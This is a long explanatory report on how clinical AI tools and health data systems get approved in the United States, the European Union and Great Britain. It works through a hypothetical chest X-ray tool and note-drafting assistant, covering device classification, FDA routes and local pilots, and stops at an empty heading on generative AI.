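# Getting clinical AI and health data systems approved: requirements, pilots and the time to full rollout

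## Who has to approve a clinical AI tool, and in what order

Clinical AI tools are programs that have learned patterns from data and that staff use in caring for patients, for example to mark suspicious areas on a scan or estimate which patients on a ward are about to get worse. Health data systems store, move or combine the records that care depends on. Before a hospital can use either kind of software routinely, several groups have to approve it. A device regulator, or an independent body working under device law, decides whether a company may sell the product. Staff responsible for patient data decide whether the software may process the records. Clinical safety staff look for ways it could injure someone, and a hospital committee decides whether to use it.

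The rules differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but the steps are similar. The provider and the supplier do most of the approval work. The provider is the hospital, practice or health system that will use the software on its patients. The supplier is the company or team that makes the software and is accountable to regulators for it.

As a hypothetical example, a group of five hospitals wants to buy a chest X-ray tool and a note-drafting assistant. The X-ray tool flags images that suggest lung cancer so that a radiologist can look at them sooner. The assistant records and transcribes consultations, then drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. The hospitals share one management but differ in their X-ray machines, patients, staffing and waiting times for CT, the more detailed scan that usually follows a suspicious X-ray.

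### What "approved" can mean

A supplier that calls its X-ray tool approved usually means it has market authorisation, the legal permission to sell or supply a medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants this permission, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of AI-enabled devices that have it at about 1,450. In the European Union, the supplier puts a CE mark on the product. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against EU law, must first certify any device above the lowest risk class. Great Britain has its own UKCA mark and still recognises the CE mark, within limits. In each case the permission covers the product, and nobody inspects the five hospitals as part of the process. The permission is tied to the product's intended purpose, which is the supplier's written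 statement of what the software is for, who uses it and on whom.

"Approved" can also refer to the use of patient data. This permission covers a particular provider's use of records for a particular purpose, so a supplier cannot include it with the product. The group has to work out for itself its legal basis for sending recordings of its patients to the assistant's servers, who will have access to them, and how long the supplier will keep them.

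National assurance checks software against standards that a health system sets for what it buys. England's version is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a form covering clinical safety, data protection, technical security, usability and the product's ability to exchange data with other systems. NHS England writes the criteria and the supplier fills in the form, but each provider's own specialists then assess the answers. NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment* suggests a different accountable officer for most parts of the form, such as the data protection officer for data and the chief information security officer for security.

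Local approval is the provider's own decision to use the tool, and it is the approval that matters to a doctor in a clinic. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check that their organisation has approved the product before they switch it on. The provider's governance committee usually decides whether staff may use a tool, where and on what conditions. It tends to decide more than once, since agreeing to a trial in one hospital does not commit it to using the tool in the provider's other hospitals.

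### The order of the steps

The fullest official list of steps for a provider comes from England. AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All adopters' guidance*, which four British regulatory and evaluation bodies publish jointly, labels each step "required" or "best practice". It begins with a question that has nothing to do with regulation, namely whether the problem needs a digital tool or has a simpler solution. After that the steps run roughly like this:

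| Step | Who decides | Main document | Status in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market authorisation (medical devices only) | The supplier itself for the lowest-risk class; an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, for the rest | UKCA or CE marking, and an entry in the register of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Law |
| Permission to use patient data | The provider, with its data protection officer | Data protection impact assessment; contract with the supplier | Law |
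| Clinical safety | The supplier for the product; the provider for its own use of the product | Clinical safety case and hazard log | Law |
| National assurance | The provider's specialists, against NHS England's criteria | Completed DTAC form | Policy |
| Local testing and pilot | Governance committee | Pilot plan and results | Policy |
| Full rollout | Governance committee, with whoever holds the budget | Recorded decision and its conditions | Policy, with a legal duty to monitor afterwards |

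A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of what a system does with personal data, the risks to people and how the provider will reduce them. A clinical safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a health IT system is acceptably safe for its stated use. It rests on a hazard log, a running list of the ways the system could harm patients, each with a risk rating, controls and an owner. In England, the standard DCB0129 covers this safety work for suppliers and DCB0160 covers it for providers, so each must do its own analysis. The supplier can foresee that its X-ray tool might miss a tumour, but only the hospital can foresee that its night staff might assume an unflagged image is clear.

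Law and policy overlap more than the last column suggests. NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes the form as not legally required, but much of what it covers is required by law anyway, including data protection and the safety standards. No law, however, obliges an English hospital to test or pilot a tool locally. Once it has met the device, data and safety duties, it could lawfully turn the tool on at all five sites at once. The remaining constraints are the hospital's own policy and the prospect of having to explain itself later to a court or to the Care Quality Commission, whose inspectors may look at how safely a provider has deployed its technology and trained its staff.

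Some of the steps can overlap. Teams often work on the data assessment and the safety case at the same time, and NHS England advises involving data and security staff early when adopting note-drafting products. But some of the order is fixed. Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients means using their data, so the team needs a legal basis for that before the test. The safety case has to come before live use, because live use can affect care. If the test counts as research, the team may also need research approvals.

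In the United States, federal privacy law applies and the FDA authorises devices, but hospitals have no compulsory counterpart to the DTAC form. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, on matters such as governance, privacy and bias. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) describes the guidance as non-binding, and the certification that followed is also optional (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*). This leaves more of the checking to each hospital, and hospitals vary in how much they do. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* that most US hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds assess them for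 accuracy and half for bias. In the European Union, all member states share device law and data protection law, but each country runs its own health service, so the steps between the CE mark and the hospital's decision depend on the country.

When one organisation in England buys software for several others, NHS England expects the buyer to assess it, but each organisation that receives it still has its own duty to make sure it meets the requirements. Recipients can take part in the lead organisation's assessment or review its documents. So if the five hospitals are separate legal bodies, headquarters cannot approve the software on behalf of all of them.

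### Silent running, pilot and full rollout

Local approval can come in stages. The most cautious is silent running, in which the tool operates on live data but clinicians don't see its output. The group could let the X-ray tool score every incoming image for some weeks and compare the scores with the radiologists' reports, without changing anyone's care. Hussein and colleagues found that silent monitoring is a recurring recommendation in published governance frameworks.

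Silent running works less well for the note-drafting assistant, because it would mean recording patients to produce notes that no one reads. It would still require a legal basis, a secure connection and an explanation to the patients.

A pilot is live use in a limited number of places for a limited time, to inform a decision on wider use. Radiologists at one or two of the hospitals would now see the flags and act on them. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a pilot should have a defined scope, start and finish dates, a data collection plan, agreed roles for provider and supplier, and clear criteria for success or failure. Full rollout is routine use across all the sites and patients for which the group bought the tool.

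NHS England's guidance rules out using a pilot to start before the paperwork is complete, though people sometimes treat pilots that way. A product on free trial still needs a DTAC assessment, and *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* allows pilots of note-drafting tools to run for up to four months, provided nobody uses them to bypass compliance. Any legal requirement in the table above that applies before the tool is used with patients must therefore be met before the pilot, which defers little except the decision to scale.

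### Why permission to sell is not enough

A hospital that buys an authorised X-ray tool can assume that the supplier has shown acceptable safety and performance for the intended purpose, but it does not yet know how the tool will perform with its own patients, machines and staff. The AI and Digital Regulations Service warns providers that a technology may fall short locally because of infrastructure, culture, workforce or population. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary of the American guidance in the journal *JAMA*, also recommends testing on local data.

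Hussein and colleagues give an example of how a model can fail when it moves to a new setting. In one widely used public collection of medical images, 80% of the cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, already had a chest tube in place to treat it. A model trained on those images may have learned to spot the tube, and would then do poorly on the patients who matter most, those not yet treated. Good average results on similar data would not reveal the fault. Image quality raises a similar concern. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, wants research on whether chest X-ray software works for people with scoliosis or severe obesity, who are hard to X-ray well.

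Even a tool that reads images accurately may not improve care. The best evidence for this is the LungIMPACT trial, which was randomised and followed patients through to diagnosis. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reported it in March. Five NHS trusts used a commercial product, qXR, to flag abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read those first. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* gives a median reporting time of 34 hours with the tool and 47 without. But among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with the tool and 46 without, a difference that Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes as not significant. Patients still had to wait for CT scans and clinic appointments, and those waits cancelled out the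 13 hours saved.

The trial changed only the order of the radiologists' queue, so it does not rule out other benefits, such as catching tumours that a tired reader would miss. For the invented group, an earlier flag might shorten the wait at a hospital that can scan a patient the same day, but probably not at one with a long CT queue, which extra false alarms would lengthen. In England the law on medical radiation requires a qualified person to take responsibility for evaluating each image, so the group cannot count on the tool to replace a reader. NICE notes that such software may even add to the time staff spend reviewing and reporting.

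National bodies have not settled the matter for hospitals either, and a hospital can have an authorised product and an offer of funding while being advised to wait. NICE advises against using 13 named chest X-ray products, including qXR, for clinical decisions in the NHS until there is more evidence. Centres that already use one may continue, but only within an evaluation and with a clinician reviewing every result. NICE last reviewed that guidance in February 2025. In June 2026 the British government announced £20 million to put AI X-ray tools into every NHS trust in England by 2029. Half of the trusts were already using them. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) cites early data that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight before for the most complex cases. LungIMPACT found a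 gain at the same stage, but the new data don't show whether patients get a diagnosis any sooner.

### Software that only stores or moves records

Device law covers software with a medical purpose, and much of the software a hospital runs has none in the legal sense. In the United States, the statutory definition of a device excludes software that serves as an electronic patient record, software that transfers, stores, converts or displays certain data, and software for the administrative support of a health care facility. A supplier of such a system may never deal with the FDA's reviewers.

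The other reviews still apply, and they can be more demanding than for a diagnostic tool. The X-ray tool needs images and a little information about each patient, but a platform that combines the records of five hospitals holds nearly all the information they have on their patients, so the data protection assessment is larger and a security failure would do more damage. Such a system can also injure people without offering clinical advice, for example by merging the records of two patients with the same name or losing an allergy when data moves between databases. This is why the English safety standards apply to health IT systems whether or not they are medical devices, according to NHS England's *DTAC in relation to other regulatory and assurance processes*. Suppliers whose products have access to patient data must also complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, a national self-assessment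 of data security.

A data system can also acquire device functions. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Understanding regulations of AI and digital technology in health and social care*, the team behind NHS England's Federated Data Platform, which connects data held across NHS organisations, is trying out predetermined change control plans with the AI Airlock, the MHRA's test programme for AI devices. These plans list the updates a supplier may make to an authorised device without a new application. They are useful only if some of what runs on the platform counts as a device.

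The note-drafting assistant is close to this border. In July 2026 the MHRA confirmed that a product which only transcribes and summarises a consultation, for a clinician to check, is not a medical device in Great Britain. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to hospital chiefs the same day, left responsibility for safe deployment with the hospitals. In England the group would therefore not need market authorisation for the assistant, but it would still need a clinical safety officer, a safety case, a hazard log and a data protection impact assessment. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers of these tools, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks their evidence only for completeness and endorses none of them. If the supplier later adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, the assistant becomes a device, and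 the group will have to ask about market authorisation for a product its doctors already use every day.

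## Deciding whether the software is a medical device

Only medical devices need market authorisation, so a project team has to decide whether its software is one before it can plan much else. If the note-drafting assistant is not a device, no device regulator reviews it and its supplier has no duty under device law to monitor it after the sale. If it is a device, its risk class determines whether anyone outside the supplier checks its evidence before the sale.

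Whether software is a medical device depends first on the intended purpose its supplier gives it. Under British law, that purpose is judged from the labelling, the instructions and the promotional material, including websites and sales presentations. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) describes two note-writing tools with identical functions, both of which summarise a consultation for the clinician to check. Only one is a device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer elsewhere in the materials doesn't cancel such a claim. Software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind most current scribes, may or may not be a device.

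American law also starts from the software's purpose, but whether the software is a medical device depends on what data it takes in as well. For the X-ray tool, the data is the deciding factor.

### The four American criteria

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is a device unless an exclusion covers it. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software, including some clinical decision support, which is software that gives advice or information to help with decisions about a patient's care. To qualify, a function has to meet all four of these criteria:

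1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
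4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The X-ray tool fails the first criterion. The FDA's guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), treats an X-ray as a medical image and the marking of abnormalities as analysis. The tool would still fail if the supplier explained the algorithm or promised that a radiologist would check every result. The FDA places software that triages or marks radiological images in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes.

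Under the first criterion, some software is a device even if it never connects to a scanner or a monitor. The FDA counts a single blood pressure reading as medical information but repeated measurements as a pattern. One of its examples of a device is a program that reads hourly oxygen and heart rate values, for instance from the electronic record, and warns staff that a patient is getting worse. A hospital buying a ward deterioration tool should therefore expect to see an FDA authorisation.

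The fourth criterion depends largely on how much the supplier discloses. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the supplier developed and tested the algorithm, what data it used, and which of the patient's data are missing. In another example, a program reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report and lists follow-up options. It is a device because the doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the supplier kept the development and validation data separate, or what drove the recommendation. That holds even though the supplier trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and the doctor has time to think. With fuller disclosure, the same program might fall outside device law.

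Software is also more likely to count as a device if it supports urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that a clinician with a time-critical decision to make is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning, and that people under pressure rely too much on automated suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. It therefore treats alerts for sepsis or stroke as devices. The law firm Cooley points out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA supports this concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, although doctors routinely make urgent decisions.

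### The January 2026 revision

The FDA issued the current version of this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. In the 2022 version, the FDA interpreted the third criterion as requiring a list of options, so a tool that named one treatment was a device. The law firm Covington notes that developers seemingly had to offer a list even where only one option made clinical sense.

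The FDA now says that it will exercise enforcement discretion where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This means that the agency does not expect the supplier to apply for review or register the product (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). In the FDA's examples, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test qualifies, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A program that recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics also qualifies, unless it analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

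Lawyers disagree about the legal effect. Cooley writes that software giving a single recommendation can now count as non-device software. Covington reads the change as a decision not to enforce, with the FDA's interpretation of the statute unchanged. The text of the guidance supports Covington's reading, because a single-output tool still fails the third criterion. Such a tool avoids review only under a policy that the FDA can change without going to Congress. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 text loosens some positions that the FDA had defended only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against the 2022 version.

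The main criticism is that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", which Covington says leaves the true scope of the exception open. Guidelines for a common infection may accept three antibiotics while the hospital's formulary prefers one, and it is unclear from the FDA's guidance whether a program that names the preferred drug is offering the only appropriate option. The closest the FDA comes to a test is an example in which software may present one diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable", but it gives no numerical threshold. A supplier also has to classify the product once, whereas the number of reasonable options varies from patient to patient.

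The FDA does not say where "time-critical" begins either. Its examples treat a 24-hour prediction as time-critical and a 90-day surgical risk estimate as not, which leaves a wide gap. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) add that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment. They also note that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA commissioner presented it as promoting AI innovation. The agency has addressed generative AI separately, in a discussion paper.

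This uncertainty affects what hospitals can buy. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* that developers remove useful features, such as time-sensitive alerts and specific probabilities, to avoid falling under device law. The University of California San Diego says in its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that health systems hesitate to adopt a tool that lacks FDA approval when they can't tell whether it needs it.

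The note-drafting assistant is less likely to be a device as long as it only transcribes and summarises. Covington reports that the FDA has previously treated some documentation functions as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four criteria. The firm adds that the agency's view of the full range of documentation tools remains unclear, so the group could conclude only that the assistant is probably not a device.

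### Rule 11 in the European Union

The European Union sorts medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest, and Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in IIa, or in IIb if changes in the vital signs it monitors could mean immediate danger. All other medical device software is in Class I.

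Very little software falls into the last category, because almost any software with a medical purpose informs a decision about diagnosis or treatment. COCIR, the trade association for makers of medical imaging and health IT, finds that the rule leaves very little room for Class I (*Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, 2026). Most suppliers of medical software therefore need a notified body.

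The X-ray tool is at least Class IIa. A wrongly reassuring result could delay cancer treatment, which is a good argument for IIb, and a strict reading of the rule might put the tool in Class III. The official guidance on the rule, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), is not legally binding, so the supplier and the notified body have some room to disagree. For the five hospitals, the exact class matters less than the fact that an outside body has reviewed the product. As long as the assistant only transcribes and summarises, it probably has no medical purpose and so falls outside the regulation. Its supplier would still need to justify that conclusion under EU law, which also applies in Northern Ireland, because the MHRA's guidance on these tools covers only Great Britain.

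In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 that makes Class I the default. A Commission official told RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, that the aim was to keep software with limited impact on patients out of higher classes. COCIR doubts that the text would do this. The proposed exceptions cover critical, serious and non-serious situations, and even software for non-serious situations goes into Class IIa, so it is hard to think of medical software that would stay in Class I. COCIR's members would benefit from a lighter rule, but its reading seems right on this point. The Commission's text distinguishes software that "informs" care from software that "drives" it, and a supplier could choose between those words when drafting its intended purpose. COCIR would instead ask whether a health professional oversees the output, which an auditor can check. The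 European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), but the present rule applies until a new one becomes law.

### Great Britain and the Class I problem

Great Britain still classifies devices under the older European rules that Rule 11 replaced. Software is in Class I unless a specific rule moves it up, usually the one that puts devices that allow "direct diagnosis" in Class IIa. The MHRA reads that phrase broadly, to include giving decisive information for a diagnosis and claiming to support a clinician's diagnostic work. An X-ray tool that flags suspected cancer is therefore a device and probably in Class IIa, though a supplier that claimed only that its tool reorders the reading queue could argue for Class I.

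For ambient voice tools, which listen to consultations and write them up, the MHRA's July 2026 guidance gives five examples of products that are not devices, and these go beyond plain transcription. A tool may turn a conversation into a structured list of problems and medications, or draft a discharge letter using existing facts from the patient's record. It may also suggest clinical codes, provided it matches terms that someone said and does not infer an unstated diagnosis. In each case a clinician reviews the result, and the product adds no new clinical judgement.

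The guidance reversed a requirement that some suppliers had already met. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*, NHS England asked in October 2025 for Class I status from any supplier that wanted to join its registry of these tools. The supplier of TORTUS, one of the products in the MHRA's AI Airlock test programme, had declared it a Class I device. The Royal College of Physicians objects to the departure from that policy in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say that doctors now have to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

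Patients may have lost less than this suggests, because Class I involves no independent check before sale. The supplier declares that its own product conforms and registers it. At an MHRA workshop in February 2026, participants asked the agency to explain publicly that device status is not a "quality stamp", and worried that companies were using self-certification as one (MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*). The critics have a stronger case on what happens after the sale, since device law requires suppliers to monitor devices but not other products. The workshop also discussed why a clinician's review may be a weak safeguard over time, as people check a tool's notes less carefully the more accurate it seems.

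Self-declaration is a problem well beyond scribes. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the British government, reported in September 2026 that suppliers themselves declare many AI-enabled devices to be Class I, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before use. The government has yet to respond to the Commission's recommendations. ABHI, an industry body, told the MHRA that enforcement has been especially hard to see where suppliers self-declare. The MHRA plans to move software, particularly software with AI, from Class I to higher classes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating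 software and AI*.

"MHRA-registered Class I device" in a sales brochure means that the supplier has assessed its own product. A hospital can quickly check whether anyone else has assessed it by asking for a certificate from an approved body.

### Tools a hospital builds itself

A hospital that writes its own software is both provider and supplier, so in England it would take on the clinical safety work of both. Device law fits this situation awkwardly because legislators wrote it mostly with companies that sell products in mind.

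Article 5(5) of the EU Medical Device Regulation explicitly allows a health institution to make a device and use it on its own patients without a CE mark or a notified body, under certain conditions. The device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the institution must have a quality management system and publish a declaration about the device. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and it may not manufacture the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.

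Those last conditions would restrict a hospital group inside the EU. If the five hospitals were separate legal bodies, the group could not simply move a tool built at one to the other four. It would also be hard to justify building its own X-ray tool when commercial ones exist, unless the group could show that none of them worked for its patients.

US rules for software that hospitals build themselves are unsettled. The definition of a device does not depend on who wrote the software, so on paper a hospital's own sepsis alert is as much a device as a vendor's. FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering when they make devices solely for use in their own practice, but it isn't clear that this covers a health system running a model in a dozen hospitals. UC San Diego complains that review boards overseeing research have adopted FDA standards to fill the gap. Researchers can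 then face more scrutiny than the vendor of an electronic record system whose model does the same job.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed that Congress write a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support the plan. The main argument for it is that a full application is too much to require for a model that one hospital built and keeps adjusting. However, a hospital checking its own model has much the same conflict of interest as a company that self-declares. A rule for academic centres would also not settle how to treat a similar model built by a community hospital's data team. UC Health's *Better care at lower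 cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) asks the federal government for another route, in which health systems would try out tools in supervised settings.

### What one added feature changes

If the assistant's supplier adds a panel beside the draft note to suggest diagnoses, the microphone and the language model stay the same, and the doctor still signs at the end.

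In Great Britain, the assistant becomes a medical device when it suggests diagnoses. The MHRA gives the example of a summarising tool with an optional "insights" feature that does this. The tool is a device even though the supplier's materials describe it as administrative and the screen carries a warning. Its class depends on how the clinician uses the output. If the tool estimates the probability of a disease and the supplier intends clinicians to rely on that estimate when choosing treatment, the MHRA would put it in Class IIa, and the supplier would need a certificate. In the EU, Rule 11 puts the assistant in Class IIa or higher because a suggested diagnosis is information for a diagnostic decision.

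The answer could be different in the United States. A list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can fall outside device law if the doctor can review the reasoning. The FDA can also use enforcement discretion for a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The assistant would need authorisation if it tried to detect a stroke in progress or drew conclusions from the sound of the patient's voice. The FDA already treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from coughs or recited sentences as a device. The fourth criterion may be the hardest for a language model to meet, because the supplier has to show a doctor what a suggestion is based on, and the FDA has not explained how AI products can do that.

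| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray tool that flags suspected cancer | Device, Class II | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, probably Class IIa |
| Assistant that transcribes and summarises | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Not a device |
| The same assistant, also suggesting diagnoses | Not a device, or a device under enforcement discretion, if the doctor can review the basis and the decision is not urgent; otherwise a device needing authorisation | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, Class I or IIa depending on how far clinicians rely on it |

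A feature like this can arrive in a routine update. The MHRA expects suppliers to reconsider device status with every change to a product, but the hospital also has reason to compare release notes with the intended purpose it approved. This is harder with language models, which sometimes produce suggestions nobody designed. According to the MHRA, such an output doesn't by itself give the product a new purpose, although the supplier has to design against it. Participants at the agency's workshop suggested that suppliers of products near the border publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how they keep it from becoming one. No law requires this, but the five hospitals could ask for one before they sign. They should also ask whether the supplier offers a version without the diagnosis panel. Turning the panel off locally may not be enough, since the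 tool in the MHRA's example is a device even though its insights are optional.

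## What regulators require before the software can be sold

In the United States, the supplier of the X-ray tool would usually try to show the FDA that the tool is as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. In the European Union, the supplier would have to show a notified body that the tool meets a long list of legal requirements, whether or not a similar product is on sale. Knowing which process the supplier went through helps a hospital understand what the authorisation shows.

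### The three American routes

Most AI devices reach the US market through premarket notification, known as 510(k). The supplier must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the supplier also needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

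The X-ray tool's supplier would pick an authorised product that flags suspicious images. It would then collect stored X-rays not used to develop its algorithm, ideally from several hospitals and makes of machine, and ask radiologists to decide which ones look suspicious. It could run the tool on those images and report the sensitivity (the share of suspicious images the tool flags) and the specificity (the share of clear images it does not flag). The application would also cover software testing, cybersecurity and labelling. The supplier normally wouldn't have to find out what happened to the patients.

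Suppliers can ask the FDA to comment on a test plan before they apply. The agency first checks that an application is complete, then reviews its content. Reviewers often ask questions, and the supplier has up to 180 days to answer them. If the FDA accepts the supplier's comparison with a device already on the market, it "clears" the new device.

A supplier with no suitable predicate can make a De Novo request for a low- or moderate-risk device. It must show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks and that known safeguards can control those risks. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new type of device with its own rules, and later suppliers can use the product as a predicate. In 2018, for example, the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist. Makers of other tools that reorder a radiologist's work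 have since been able to use 510(k).

The FDA reserves premarket approval for Class III devices, the highest-risk group. The supplier must provide valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies of the device itself, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA also examines how the supplier makes the device and may consult a panel of outside experts. Only this route ends in FDA "approval", although suppliers use the word in brochures for all three.

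| Route | When a supplier uses it | What the supplier has to show | FDA's review target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | 90 days |
| De Novo | Nothing similar is on sale, and the risk is low or moderate | Benefits that outweigh the risks, with safeguards that control them | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies | 180 days, or 320 with an expert panel |

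These targets leave out the days the FDA spends waiting for the supplier.

### How many devices, and how long it takes

*Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, AuntMinnie's report on a study in the journal *Cureus*, lists 1,430 AI devices authorised by the FDA as of the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 came through 510(k), and the agency authorised 331 in 2025. The total had passed 1,500 by September 2026, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the devices on the 2025 list, while pathology had nine and psychiatry none. A company with a chest X-ray tool therefore has many possible predicates, but one with an AI tool for psychiatry has to look outside the list or request a new device type.

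The best figures on review times come from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), a study of 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo, though only nine devices took the latter route. Radiology devices had a median of 146 days. Across all 168, the middle half took between 106 and 230 days, and the slowest took 887. The sample, taken from the FDA's list in May 2025, is probably incomplete. The paper describes 168 as a record, which would put the total for 2023 and 2024 below 336, but AuntMinnie's yearly averages imply about 460.

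These times run from submission to decision, so they include the time suppliers spend answering questions, which helps explain why the 510(k) median is well above the 90-day target. They exclude all work before submission, including collecting the images, paying radiologists to read them, testing the software and writing the application. If a supplier tells the five hospitals to expect clearance in five months, the hospitals need to know whether it has submitted its application.

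Some tools could stop needing FDA review before sale. In early 2026 the FDA took comments on a petition to exempt radiology software from 510(k) review if it detects, diagnoses or triages findings on images. The American College of Radiology (2026) was among those that responded. Exempt tools would still be medical devices, but the FDA would not review their test results before hospitals bought them.

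### What the published evidence leaves out

The FDA publishes a summary of each 510(k) and De Novo decision, and researchers have repeatedly checked what these summaries contain. Of the 168 summaries in the 2024 group, 49 reported both sensitivity and specificity, 73 reported sex, and 26 (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity. Reporting of race or ethnicity had improved from 3.6% in an earlier review, which the researchers cite, of 692 devices authorised up to 2023. In that review, fewer than 2% of summaries linked to a peer-reviewed study of the device's performance.

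Evidence missing from the summary may still be in the full application, which reviewers see. Some of the missing figures also wouldn't apply, such as sensitivity for software that only sharpens images. But a hospital sees only the summary and whatever else the supplier agrees to share. In five out of six cases, the hospital can't tell from the summary whether the test patients resembled its own in race or ethnicity.

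This information matters because performance can differ a good deal between groups, and an average over everyone tested would hide the difference. The 2024 study cites a review of 11 studies of cardiovascular AI, nine of which found significant differences between racial and ethnic groups. The widest gap in sensitivity was 52.6% against 39.6%, between Black and White patients.

The predicates are another weak point. About a third of those behind the 2024 clearances did not use machine learning, so a learned algorithm can reach the market by comparison with software that works quite differently. The law allows this if the data support equivalence. However, each new device may then serve as the predicate for the next, and small differences could add up along the chain. The predicates were at least recent, with a median age of 2.2 years.

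According to a systematic review cited in the 2024 study, nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were advertised with capabilities that their cleared indications for use don't include. A hospital can check for this by comparing a device's brochure with the FDA's public summary.

Defenders of 510(k) are right that, under the law, substantial equivalence was not meant to show that patients benefit. Congress created the route in 1976 so that a new version of a familiar device could be sold without proving everything again. Requiring an outcome trial for each of 300 or so AI devices a year would also be impractical, and the results might depend more on the hospital than on the product, as the waits for CT in the LungIMPACT trial suggest. But none of this justifies leaving out test results by sex, race or type of machine, which bear on equivalence and are easy to publish if the supplier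 already has them.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that suppliers describe their training and test data, report performance in subgroups and plan how they will monitor the device. It also encourages a short public "model card" with the main facts. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, its lower-priority group, for the year that ended in September 2026. The list shows only what the FDA plans to publish, so suppliers should check its guidance database to see whether the draft has been finalized. Guidance on when a 510(k) needs clinical data, and on choosing a predicate, was further from publication, on a list of documents "under construction".

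### Generative AI and the FDA's discussion paper

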